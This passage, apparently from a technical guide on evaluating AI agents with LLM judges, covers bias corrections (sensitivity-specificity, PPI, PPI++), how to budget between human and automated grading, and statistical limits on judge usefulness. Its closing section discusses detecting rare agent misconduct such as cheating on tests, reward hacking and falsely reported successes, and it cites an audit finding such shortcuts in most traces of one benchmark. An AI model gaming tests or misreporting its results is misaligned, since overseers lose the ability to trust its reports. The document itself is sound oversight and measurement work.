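The sensitivity is 54/60 = 0.9 and the specificity is 32/40 = 0.8, so the corrected rate is again 57.1%. The three terms in the variance formula are 0.00024, 0.00073 and 0.00049. Dividing their sum by 0.7² gives a variance of 0.0030 and a 95% margin of 10.7 points. A developer who treated the error rates as exact would report a margin of only 4.3 points. Even an unlimited number of judge grades would reduce the true margin only to 9.8 points.

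For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct and one imaginary wrong verdict to each column of the calibration table, so that a judge can't appear perfect by luck. With that adjustment, the interval here is 45% to 68%.

The 100 human grades alone would give 60% plus or minus 9.6 points, a slightly narrower interval than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grades alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction helps only when Youden's index is above about 0.71, even with unlimited judge grades.

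### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the judge's error rates. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the true rate equals the judge's average grade plus the average difference between the human grade and the judge's. The judge-only runs provide an estimate of the judge's average, and the human-graded sample provides an estimate of the difference:

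PPI estimate = mean judge grade on n runs + mean (human grade − judge grade) on m runs

In the example, the judge's grade is too high on eight runs and too low on six, so the mean difference is (6 − 8)/100 = −0.02. The estimate is 0.60 − 0.02 = 58.0%.

The estimate is unbiased because the human-graded runs are a random sample. Averaged over all possible samples, the mean difference in the sample equals the mean difference over all runs, whatever mistakes the judge makes. Even a judge that passed every run would cause no bias. Its average would be 100%, the mean difference would be −40 points, and the estimate would be 60%, the same as from the human grades alone.

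Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which is

p(1 − p)/n + v/m

where v is the variance of the difference between the two grades. For pass-or-fail grades, v is the share of runs on which the human and the judge disagree, minus the square of the mean difference. Here v = 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.1396, and the 95% margin is 7.9 points. For human grades alone, the figure in place of v would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The judge helps because it disagrees with people on only 14% of runs. If it disagreed on 30%, this estimate would be less precise than one that ignored the judge.

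A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this problem by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

PPI++ estimate = mean human grade + λ × (mean judge grade on n runs − mean judge grade on m runs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In this example, a λ of about 0.65 minimises the variance and gives an estimate of 0.60 + 0.65 × (0.60 − 0.62) = 58.7%.

| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% margin |
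|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60.0% | 3.0 points, ignoring bias |
| Human grades alone | 60.0% | 9.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 57.1% | 10.7 points |
| PPI | 58.0% | 7.9 points |
| PPI++ | 58.7% | 7.1 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes on pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as the human sample. The average 90% interval for a win rate was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity-specificity correction. But the judges were poor, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given an interval about 25 points wide, so these judges seem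 to have added no precision.

The accuracy of PPI depends on its human-graded sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns developers not to adjust the judge's prompt on the human-graded runs they will use for the correction. If they did, the judge would make fewer errors on those runs than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform, as long as every run has a known chance of being chosen. The developer divides each difference between the human grade and the judge's score by that chance before averaging over all runs. In a cascade, for example, people could grade every run where the judge's confidence is low and a random 5% of the others. Each difference in the 5% would count 20 times. The human grades from a cascade can then be used to estimate a success rate, though a few errors among the judge's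 high-confidence scores would make the estimate noisy.

### Reusing the human grades

One advantage of the sensitivity-specificity correction is that a developer may be able to reuse it for a new agent. Suppose the judge in the example grades an agent that succeeds in only 30% of its runs, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 41% of the runs. Correcting with the old sensitivity and specificity gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 30%, the true success rate. PPI with the old human sample would subtract two points and give 39%.

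Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. When the success rate differed between the calibration and test data, PPI was biased but the sensitivity-specificity correction was not. However, they assumed that the judge's error rates were the same in both sets. PPI does not require this assumption when its human-graded sample comes from the runs being evaluated.

### Comparing two agents

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how a shared correction can fail when a judge errs differently on two agents. Correcting both agents' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity divides the raw difference between them by Youden's index. This enlarges any part of the difference that comes from the judge's errors along with the real part.

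For example, suppose agents A and B both succeed half the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both, but its specificity is 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B, so it passes 55% of A's runs and 60% of B's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives 50.0% and 57.1%, which widens the false gap from 5 points to 7.1.

Fiedler tested the methods on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, answered by two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges received each model's reasoning but not its final answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

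| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared sensitivity and specificity | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

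In biology, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. Youden's index was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead but overestimated its lead. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so this error may come partly from an unlucky calibration sample.

Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's index separately for each model and reporting the difference between the models with an interval. If that interval excludes zero, a shared correction is hard to defend, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove the correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the two models were almost tied. The check also requires human grades for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

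Judges of agents have the same problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents on 250 software issues, with test results as the reference. The three judges saw only the issue and the agent's proposed code change. The judge GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed changes, depending on the agent. On the same tasks, all three judges tended to accept more failures from the stronger agents. Li found this pattern again with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands.

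This matters most when a developer compares a new version of an agent with the old one. Between two configurations based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test results fell by 0.4 points, but two of the judges' scores rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. Across 20 pairs of versions, correcting the new version's scores with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges' low accuracy is part of the reason. Gemini 3.5 Flash typically accepted about 66% of failures and 90% of successes, so its Youden's index was around 0.25 and the correction multiplied errors by about four.

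The same kind of correction raised the average error only from 4.3 to 6.7 points on web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench. That was still a larger relative increase than in any of Li's simulations with judges whose error rates were the same for every agent.

A judge can treat agents differently without knowing which agent it is grading, because agents produce different kinds of runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which a GPT-4o judge's sensitivity was 0.88 on the shortest third of runs and 0.36 on the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get a lower score from this judge even if it succeeded just as often.

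Measuring error rates separately for each kind of run takes many human grades. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds of run, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 human grades from other agents, only 21% of the target agent's runs were of a kind with at least five graded successes and five graded failures. With 4,800 grades, that share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Human grades for a random 12% of the target agent's own runs reduced the error to about 2 points.

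If no one has graded a certain kind of run, it may only be possible to give a range for the success rate. Suppose 20% of an agent's runs are of that kind, and successes among the other 80% make up 44.5% of all runs. Runs of the ungraded kind could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the true rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

The most reliable way to compare two agents is to choose tasks at random and have people grade both agents' runs on them. PPI then works on the difference between the agents:

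difference = mean judge difference on all tasks + mean (human difference − judge difference) on the human-graded tasks

In Li's simulated comparisons on AgentRewardBench, 95% intervals from PPI++ with 40 human-graded tasks contained the reference difference 93.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for intervals from the judge's raw scores.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

With few human grades, a correction may rely on estimated error rates that are far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address this by limiting how far the estimates can move. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the success rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best explain all the grades. If a, b, c and d are the human-graded successes passed, successes failed, failures passed and failures failed, and the judge passes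 P and fails F of the other runs, the method maximises

a log(xs) + b log(x(1 − s)) + c log((1 − x)(1 − t)) + d log((1 − x)t) + P log(p) + F log(1 − p)

where p = sx + (1 − t)(1 − x), as before. Shen and colleagues estimate failure rates, but the calculation is the same.

The human-graded sample sets the limits on sensitivity and specificity. By default, these are 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 75% probability given the sample and a prior that treats all values as equally likely. In the worked example, the sensitivity must be between about 0.84 and 0.93 and the false positive rate between about 0.14 and 0.29. Without limits, the best fit has a sensitivity of 0.89, a false positive rate of 0.19 and a success rate of 58.7%, which is also the PPI++ estimate. The first two values are within the limits, so the limits don't change the result here. They matter when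 the judge-only runs would otherwise move the fit towards error rates that are unlikely given the human grades.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe responses. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, so the typical error was up to about 5% smaller. A version that groups the data by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when human grades were scarce.

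The improvement comes with some bias. Limits so tight that they exclude the true error rates pull the estimate in the wrong direction, while very loose limits have no effect. The mathematical analysis covers only error rates fixed at single values, not limits calculated from the same human grades as the estimate. PPI++ therefore seems safer for a published interval, while constrained likelihood may be useful for internal estimates based on a few dozen human grades.

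### What to report

High agreement with human graders is not enough to justify publishing raw automated scores. In an example from Arawjo, a panel of six LLM judges graded 860 student essays on four topics. The panel agreed well with human graders (a weighted kappa of 0.66), but its scores differed significantly between topics and the human scores did not. The panel had rated essays on one topic too high and those on another too low. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) with 30 human grades per topic removed the false difference between topics.

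Scores from different judges are not interchangeable. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same responses. GPT-5.2 was stricter in 14 of the 18 comparisons that showed a significant difference, so a score is hard to interpret unless the report names the judge.

Drawing on the checklists from Fiedler and Arawjo, a report of judge-based scores should state at least:

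- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings
- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many runs the judge graded, how many people graded, and how the developer chose the human-graded runs
- whether the developer used any of those runs to tune the judge
- who the human graders were, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements
- the four counts of human and judge verdicts for each agent, from which readers can calculate the judge's error rates
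- an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human sample
- for comparisons, whether the agents share a correction and how much Youden's index differs between them

The report should also say whether the developer fixed the number of human grades in advance. The interval becomes unreliable if the developer stops collecting grades as soon as it looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of 3,000 runs each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. They describe a wider interval, called a confidence sequence, that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

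For the worked example, the result could read: "We estimate a success rate of 58.7% (95% interval 51.6% to 65.8%), using PPI++ with 1,000 judge-graded runs and 100 randomly chosen runs that people also graded. On those 100, the judge passed 54 of 60 successes and 8 of 40 failures."

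## Dividing a budget between automated and human grading

A developer who corrects a judge's scores with human grades has to decide how many of each to buy. Even when a human grade costs 100 times as much as an automated one, the developer should usually spend most of the money on human grades, because the small human sample causes most of the uncertainty. Automated grades mainly add to the precision gained from each human grade, by an amount that depends on how often the judge agrees with people. For the judges of agents discussed so far, one human grade combined with automated grades gives at most about as much precision as two and a half human grades alone.

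### The optimal human-label fraction

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best split for estimating an average, such as an agent's success rate. The judge grades every run at a cost of c_g per run, and people also grade a random fraction f of the runs at a cost of c_h per run. As in PPI, the human grades correct the judge's average, so the estimate is unbiased for any f. The best f gives the estimate the smallest variance for a budget B.

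If people graded all N runs, the variance would be V/N, where V is the variance of the human grades. For pass-or-fail grades and a success rate x, V is x(1 − x), or 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Leaving some runs to the judge adds a penalty. It depends on d, the mean squared difference between the two grades, which for pass-or-fail grades is the share of runs on which they disagree:

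variance = [V + d × (1/f − 1)] / N

A run costs c_g + f × c_h on average, so the budget pays for N = B / (c_g + f × c_h) runs. Substituting this gives

variance × B = (c_g + f × c_h) × (V − d + d/f)

Multiplying out the right-hand side leaves two terms that depend on f. The term f × c_h × (V − d) grows with f, because money spent on people can't pay for more runs. The term c_g × d / f shrinks as f grows, because a larger human sample measures the judge's errors better. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

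f = √[(c_g / c_h) × d / (V − d)]

and the variance is then

[√(c_g × (V − d)) + √(c_h × d)]² / B

If d is at least c_h × V / (c_h + c_g), the formula gives a fraction of 1 or more, and people should grade every run.

Suppose the automated judge costs $1 a run, a person costs $100, the budget is $10,000 and the agent succeeds half the time. People alone could grade 100 runs, which would give a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. The table shows how much different judges would reduce that error if they wrongly passed runs as often as they wrongly failed them.

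| Judge disagrees with people on | Human-label fraction | Runs | Human grades | Standard error | Standard error with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 5.0% | 1,667 | 83 | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 8.2% | 1,091 | 89 | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 15% | 12.2% | 755 | 92 | 4.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 20.0% | 476 | 95 | 4.7 points | 4.3 points |
| 25% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 5.0 points | 4.6 points |

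The number of human grades hardly changes. With an automated judge that has a 10% error rate, $8,909 of the $10,000 still pays for human grades, and the remaining $1,091 buys automated grades for 1,091 runs. Human grading alone would cost about $19,800 for the same precision, so using this judge cuts the cost by about half.

A judge with a 25% error rate doesn't help ordinary PPI, because the cut-off is 24.75%, or about 24% for a developer who can save the judge's fee by not using it. PPI++ can still benefit from such a judge because it gives the judge's grades less weight. For PPI++, V × (1 − ρ²) replaces d in the formulas, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a similar adjustment in their experiments.

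The exact fraction of runs that people grade matters little. If the judge errs on 10% of runs, having people grade 5% or 15% of them instead of 8.2% would increase the standard error by less than 2%. The judge's accuracy matters much more than its price. Replacing this judge, which costs $1 a run, with one that errs on only 5% of runs would be worthwhile at any price up to about $8.60 a run.

### When the agent's runs cost money

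The formula assumes that runs are free, which is true if the developer has already run the agent for another purpose. If each run costs c_a, another run to grade costs c_a + c_g before any person sees it, and the fraction becomes

f = √[((c_a + c_g) / c_h) × d / (V − d)]

When runs are expensive, the developer should have humans grade a larger share of them, to learn more from each run. Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5.60 per task on OSWorld-Pro. Adding that cost to the example with a 10% error rate raises the share of runs graded by humans from 8.2% to 21%. The budget then covers 363 runs and 76 human grades, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 5.1 for human grades alone.

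At PaperBench's prices, the judge saves much less when runs have to be produced as well as graded. A run costs about $400, grading it with the o3-mini judge costs $66, and grading it with an expert costs an assumed $1,200. If the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts with a 10% error rate, people should grade 19% of existing runs but 51% of new ones. Using the judge reduces the cost of reaching a given precision by 34% on existing runs, but by only 7% on new runs, where the total includes the cost of producing them.

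The number of runs may also be limited. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume an unlimited supply and leave the finite case to future work. OSWorld-Pro has 305 labelled runs, far fewer than the 1,091 in the example above. With the same $10,000, a developer's best option is then to have the judge grade all 305 for $305 and spend the rest on 97 human grades, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. Running the agent several times on each task would provide more runs, but repeats of a task tend to have similar outcomes and so add less information than new tasks.

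### Sending people the uncertain runs

People can grade some kinds of run more often than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best rate of human grading for a run is proportional to the square root of the automated judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 100%. For pass-or-fail grades, the expected squared error is the probability that the judge is wrong. When it is high enough, people grade every such run and the judge's verdict no longer matters.

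Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of easy runs and 18% of hard ones, and half of the runs are hard. The error rate is nine times as high on hard runs, so people should grade them three times as often, in this case 11.0% of hard runs and 3.7% of easy ones. This lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 3.2 points, a gain equivalent to an 18% cut in cost.

The gain depends on how well the developer can predict the judge's errors. Even a developer who knew exactly which runs the judge got wrong would have to pay people to grade them, so a judge with a 10% error rate could never reduce the cost below about 10% of what it would be if people graded every run. Real confidence values are much less informative, and a few errors made with high confidence can make the estimate noisy. Giving every run a minimum chance of human grading, perhaps a few per cent, limits this problem.

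Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out a simpler version with two groups of items, in which people can grade a different share of each group. In one example, each group has 500 items, and the judge's grades explain 80% of the variance in human grades in one group and 30% in the other. To match the precision of 200 human grades, people need to grade 33 items in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in all, compared with 101 if they grade the same share of both groups. The largest saving Kim found from using different shares was 12.9%, with a judge that was very good on one group and almost useless on the other.

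*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* reports a larger total saving on Chatbot Arena. Active sampling estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, with a typical error of five points, for about 40% of what the expensive grader alone would have cost. The figure was about 50% when the test included only the easiest and hardest quarters of the comparisons. But the expensive grader in these tests was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgements, not a person. The cheap grader was a small Gemma model trained to predict that vote, which is probably easier than predicting what people prefer.

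A test with human labels used questions whose answers had to be correct and supported by a document. Splitting the budget between automated and human grading again beat human grading alone, but choosing uncertain items for human grading was only slightly better than choosing at random. A policy that selected items using the judge's exact errors often did much better than the real one, so better confidence estimates could still make active sampling worthwhile.

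*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a related rule for comparing several models, where the developer must also choose which pair to ask people about. The judge's prediction is one input to a statistical model of human preferences, which can learn to give that input no weight if the judge is poor.

### The cold start

All these rules depend on quantities that the developer doesn't know at the start. The uniform rate requires V and d, and active sampling also requires the judge's error probability on each run. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of estimating these values. Taking them from similar earlier evaluations produced the 40% result. Estimating them from the first 200 items, labelled by the expensive grader, still improved on using that grader alone, but by less.

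At $100 each, 200 labels would cost $20,000, twice the whole budget in the example. A much smaller pilot is enough to set a uniform rate of human grading. If a developer expects a 10% error rate and has people grade 10% of runs, the standard error will be less than 4% above the minimum even if the true error rate is 5% or 20%. But a pilot of a few dozen runs can't show where the judge errs, so a developer without earlier data should probably start with a uniform rate.

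### The factor-of-two limit

No budget for automated grades, however large, can replace the human sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much a judge can help any unbiased estimate based on a random sample. With unlimited free automated grades, each human grade is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human grades without the judge. PPI++ reaches this limit, so a more elaborate correction of the same pass-or-fail verdicts can't beat it.

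Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they grade. If A is the judge's rate of agreement with the true grades and b is the model's success rate, then

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b implies ρ² ≤ 0.5

and a human grade is worth at most two. The judge can therefore save at most half of the human grades.

Suppose, for example, that an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the judge makes ten errors, so A and b are both 90%. The judge is most useful if it correctly fails the ten unsuccessful runs and wrongly fails ten successful ones. Only half of the runs it fails are then real failures, and people are still needed to find out how many. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and each human grade is worth 1.8 grades made without the judge. If the judge instead passed every run, it would also make ten errors, but ρ would be zero and it would not reduce the number of human grades needed.

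Dorner and colleagues intend the comparison between A and b for tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform. In multiple-choice exams, for example, a judge that can't answer a question can't reliably grade answers to it. For agents, b is simply the accuracy of a grader that passes every run, so the theorem applies whenever the judge is no more accurate than that grader. By symmetry, it also applies when the judge is no more accurate than a grader that fails every run.

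The published results for agents make it possible to test the condition. The correlation follows from the four counts:

ρ = (agreed passes × agreed failures − false positives × false negatives) / √(product of the row and column totals)

For the Claude judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, this is (32 × 54 − 2 × 12) / √(44 × 56 × 34 × 66) = 0.72. The table gives the same calculation for other graders. The last row uses the automatic grading on CORE-Bench Hard as the judge, on the assumption that manual grading changed verdicts only from failure to success.

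| Grader and runs | Agent's success rate | Agreement | ρ² | Most that a human grade is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, *MM-ToolSandBox* | 44% | 80% | 0.38 | 1.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, *MM-ToolSandBox* | 44% | 86% | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B, *MM-ToolSandBox* | 44% | 87% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, *iOSWorld* | 41% | 89% | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Universal Verifier, 140 web runs | 58% | 81% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
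| Automatic grading, CORE-Bench Hard | 95.5% | 82% | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The theorem's condition holds only in the last row. In the others, the judge agrees with people much more often than the agent succeeds, yet the saving is close to a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues found the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below two even when a strong model judged a somewhat weaker one, and exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

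A looser limit has also been proved for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it grades, with ε no greater than 1, a human grade is worth at most 2/ε. The Claude judge made 14 errors where the agents failed 56 times, so ε is 0.25 and the limit is eight. The actual value was only 2.1, so developers would get a better estimate by calculating ρ² from their own data.

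The limit will matter more as agents improve. With a judge that has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, each human grade is worth up to 2.8 human grades without the judge when the agent succeeds half the time, 2.1 at an 80% success rate, 1.6 at 90% and 1.3 at 95%. The gain shrinks because false alarms make up a growing share of the failures the judge reports. It also shrinks for agents that almost always fail, because missed failures make up a growing share of the successes the judge reports.

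Developers can get around the limit when grading is far easier than doing the task, for instance when the judge can look up the result in a database. They can also do so if they have enough labelled data to train a specialised judge. Judges that report a probability instead of a plain verdict do slightly better. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using its probabilities raised the factor to just above two for a model that was 5% less accurate. Active sampling can also help, but in tests with separate groups of items, judges rarely saved more than half of the labels when grading the strongest models.

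The saving in money is smaller than the saving in human labels because automated grades also cost money. With ρ² at 0.5 and an automated judge that costs a hundredth as much per grade as a person, a budget is as effective as one 1.65 times as large spent only on human grading. Cutting the judge's price by 90% raises this multiple only to 1.88.

### Balancing money and uncertainty

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, arrive at the same square-root rule for judges that give continuous scores. Their method uses a small set of reference grades to learn what average grade goes with each judge score, then applies this to the remaining items. The variance has two parts, one that shrinks with the number of judge scores n and one that shrinks with the number of reference grades m. The best ratio is

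m / n = √(judge price / reference price) × √(reference part / judge part)

where the two parts are variances per item. With V − d as the judge part and d as the reference part, this is the formula for f above.

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a test for an evaluation that has already started. When the budget is divided optimally, the human sample's share of the variance equals its share of the spending. In the example with a 10% error rate, both are 89%. If the human sample accounts for more of the variance than of the spending, the developer should buy more human grades. Otherwise, the developer should spend the money on more runs.

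Their own experiment fails this test. They judged 1,000 chatbot answers with GPT-4.1 nano and bought reference grades for 50 of them, or 5%. Those 50 grades accounted for about 90% of the variance but only 44% of the spending. The rule gives an optimal fraction of 17%. For the same money, they could have judged about 490 answers and bought 83 reference grades, which would have lowered the standard error by around 13%. As in the Chatbot Arena test above, the reference grader was a language model. It was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much as the judge. A human expert would cost far more relative to the judge, so 17% is not a general recommendation.

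Landesberg and Narayan kept the 5% sample because it was enough for ranking. With 5,000 prompts, it correctly ordered 99% of pairs among five chatbot configurations, at a fourteenth of the cost of reference grades for everything. But one of the five was instructed to be unhelpful, which made it easy to rank. Ranking two similar agents would require a larger sample.

When several systems share one set of reference grades, the cost per system falls, but the best ratio of reference grades to prompts rises. For P systems it rises by a factor of √P, so 17% for one system becomes 38% for five. Sharing works only if the judge's scores mean the same thing for every system. In a test on programming problems, a calibration based on GPT-4o's answers failed for two of the four other configurations. One of those two was GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge and overrated its own answers by 6.5 points.

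Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the calibration with 50 to 200 reference grades per system. At $100 a grade, this costs $5,000 to $20,000 for each agent. The check can still miss a biased score. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of runs, 50 grades have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point bias, and 200 grades have the same chance of detecting a six-point bias.

### Planning for a required precision

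Some developers start with the precision they need instead of a budget. Kim adapts the power calculation used in clinical trials, which finds the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. The developer first calculates n*, the number of human grades that would be enough without a judge. If the judge grades N items, the number of human grades required is

n = n* × N × (1 − ρ²) / (N − n* × ρ²)

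For a target (n*) of 200 and ρ² of 0.70, grading 2,000 items with the judge reduces the number of human grades needed to 65. Grading 400 items with the judge reduces it to 93. The number can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge grades.

Comparing two agents often means trying to detect a ten-point difference between success rates near 50%, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. With human grades alone, this would require about 392 runs per agent. If the Claude judge from *MM-ToolSandBox* graded 1,000 runs of each agent and was equally accurate on both, 235 human grades per agent would be enough. More automated grades could lower that number, but never below 186. Running both agents on the same tasks would usually lower all these numbers.

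The main weakness of this calculation is that ρ² has to be estimated from a pilot. If 50 runs give a correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval for ρ² is roughly 0.27 to 0.67, so the minimum number of human grades could be anywhere from 33% to 73% of n*. A developer who needs a guaranteed level of power should plan with a value of ρ² near the lower end of its interval.

### Repeated queries and several judges

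The developer also has to decide whether to query the judge more than once about the same item. Saha and colleagues aim to keep the largest error in any item's average score as small as possible. Their method queries the judge a few times about every item, estimates how much each item's scores vary, and gives more queries to the items with more variable scores. If the variance is 1 for one answer and 4 for another, the first should get two of ten queries and the second eight, which gives both averages a variance of 0.5. In tests on written answers, the method needed almost half as many queries as the closest practical alternative for the same worst-case error.

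*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. For each item, the best choice is the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. A $0.05 judge with a variance of 4 (a product of 0.20) is therefore a better choice than a $0.80 judge with a variance of 0.5 (a product of 0.40). To limit the worst error, the developer should divide the budget between items in proportion to each item's lowest product, or to limit the average squared error, in proportion to the square root of that product.

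Both methods assume that a judge's scores for an item average out to the true score, which is doubtful for agent runs. On *OSReward*, ten gradings per run raised a single-call judge's accuracy only from 82.2% to 83.5%. In the $10,000 example, ten $1 gradings per run with that judge would add more in fees than the small gain in accuracy could offset. The standard error would rise from 4.5 points to 5.0, and the developer would do just as well with human grading alone.

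### A procedure

The following steps apply the uniform rule to a developer with $10,000, existing runs and the same prices of $1 and $100.

1. **Pilot.** The developer draws 40 runs at random and has both the judge and a person grade them, for $4,040. The judge's prompt must be final by then. If the behaviour of interest is rare, a random pilot will contain too few examples to be useful.

2. **Estimate.** The person passes 22 of the 40 runs and the judge disagrees on five. V is then 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 and d is 0.125, which gives a human-label fraction of 10.1%. The true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%, but the standard error isn't very sensitive to the fraction.

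3. **Allocate.** The budget covers 10,000 / (1 + 10.1) = 901 runs, of which people should grade 91. The pilot was a random sample, so it counts towards both totals. The developer therefore buys 861 more automated grades and 51 more human grades, with the new human-graded runs also chosen at random. The expected standard error is 3.9 points, compared with 5.0 for human grades alone.

4. **Recheck.** After about half of the new human grades, the developer recalculates V and d and compares the human sample's share of the variance with its share of the spending. If they are far apart, the remaining money should go to the side with the larger share of variance relative to its cost. If the judge now disagrees with people on 25% of runs or more, the developer should use PPI++ or spend the rest on human grades.

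Unell, Dullerud and colleagues study how many human grades are needed to measure a judge's performance in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. According to Kim, they found that grouping similar items and sampling across the groups measures agreement more accurately. The developer would need to weight a pilot chosen this way before pooling it with the later random sample.

If the developer uses active sampling after the pilot, the runs that humans grade in the pilot and those they grade later have different chances of selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues make a separate estimate from each set and average the two, giving more weight to the estimate with the lower variance.

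A new version of the agent needs its own human grades, but the developer can usually skip the pilot because the old values of V and d are accurate enough to choose the human-label fraction.

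## Finding rare misconduct

A developer may want to know whether an agent ever cheats on a test, causes harmful side effects or reports a success it didn't achieve. When such behaviour is rare, most of an automated judge's flags are false alarms, even if the judge is correct on 95% of runs. People therefore have to check the flags, and also read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

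### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and misbehaves in 1% of them. A judge detects 90% of the misconduct and also flags 5% of the other runs.

| | Misconduct | Proper conduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are real, a precision of 15%. The judge's accuracy is 95%, which is worse than the 99% of a judge that never flags anything. If r is the misconduct rate, s the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

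precision = s × r / (s × r + a × (1 − r))

The same judge would have a precision of 95% if half of all runs contained misconduct, 67% at a rate of 10%, and 2% at a rate of 0.1%. For rare behaviour, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than improving detection does. At a misconduct rate of 1%, cutting this judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise its precision to 48%, whereas catching every case would raise it to only 17%.

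Misconduct can be common. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of unintended shortcuts and reward hacking (exploiting the test instead of doing the task) in 67.0% of the traces from one science benchmark. When misconduct is this common, most flags are right and the methods for estimating a success rate work well.

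Those methods work badly when only 1% of runs involve misconduct. False positives and false negatives can cancel out in a success rate, but here there are 495 false positives and 10 false negatives, so the judge flags nearly six times as many runs as it should. Correcting for the judge's error rates requires knowing them very precisely. If the developer assumes a false positive rate of 5% and it is really 6%, the corrected misconduct rate is 2.2% instead of 1%.

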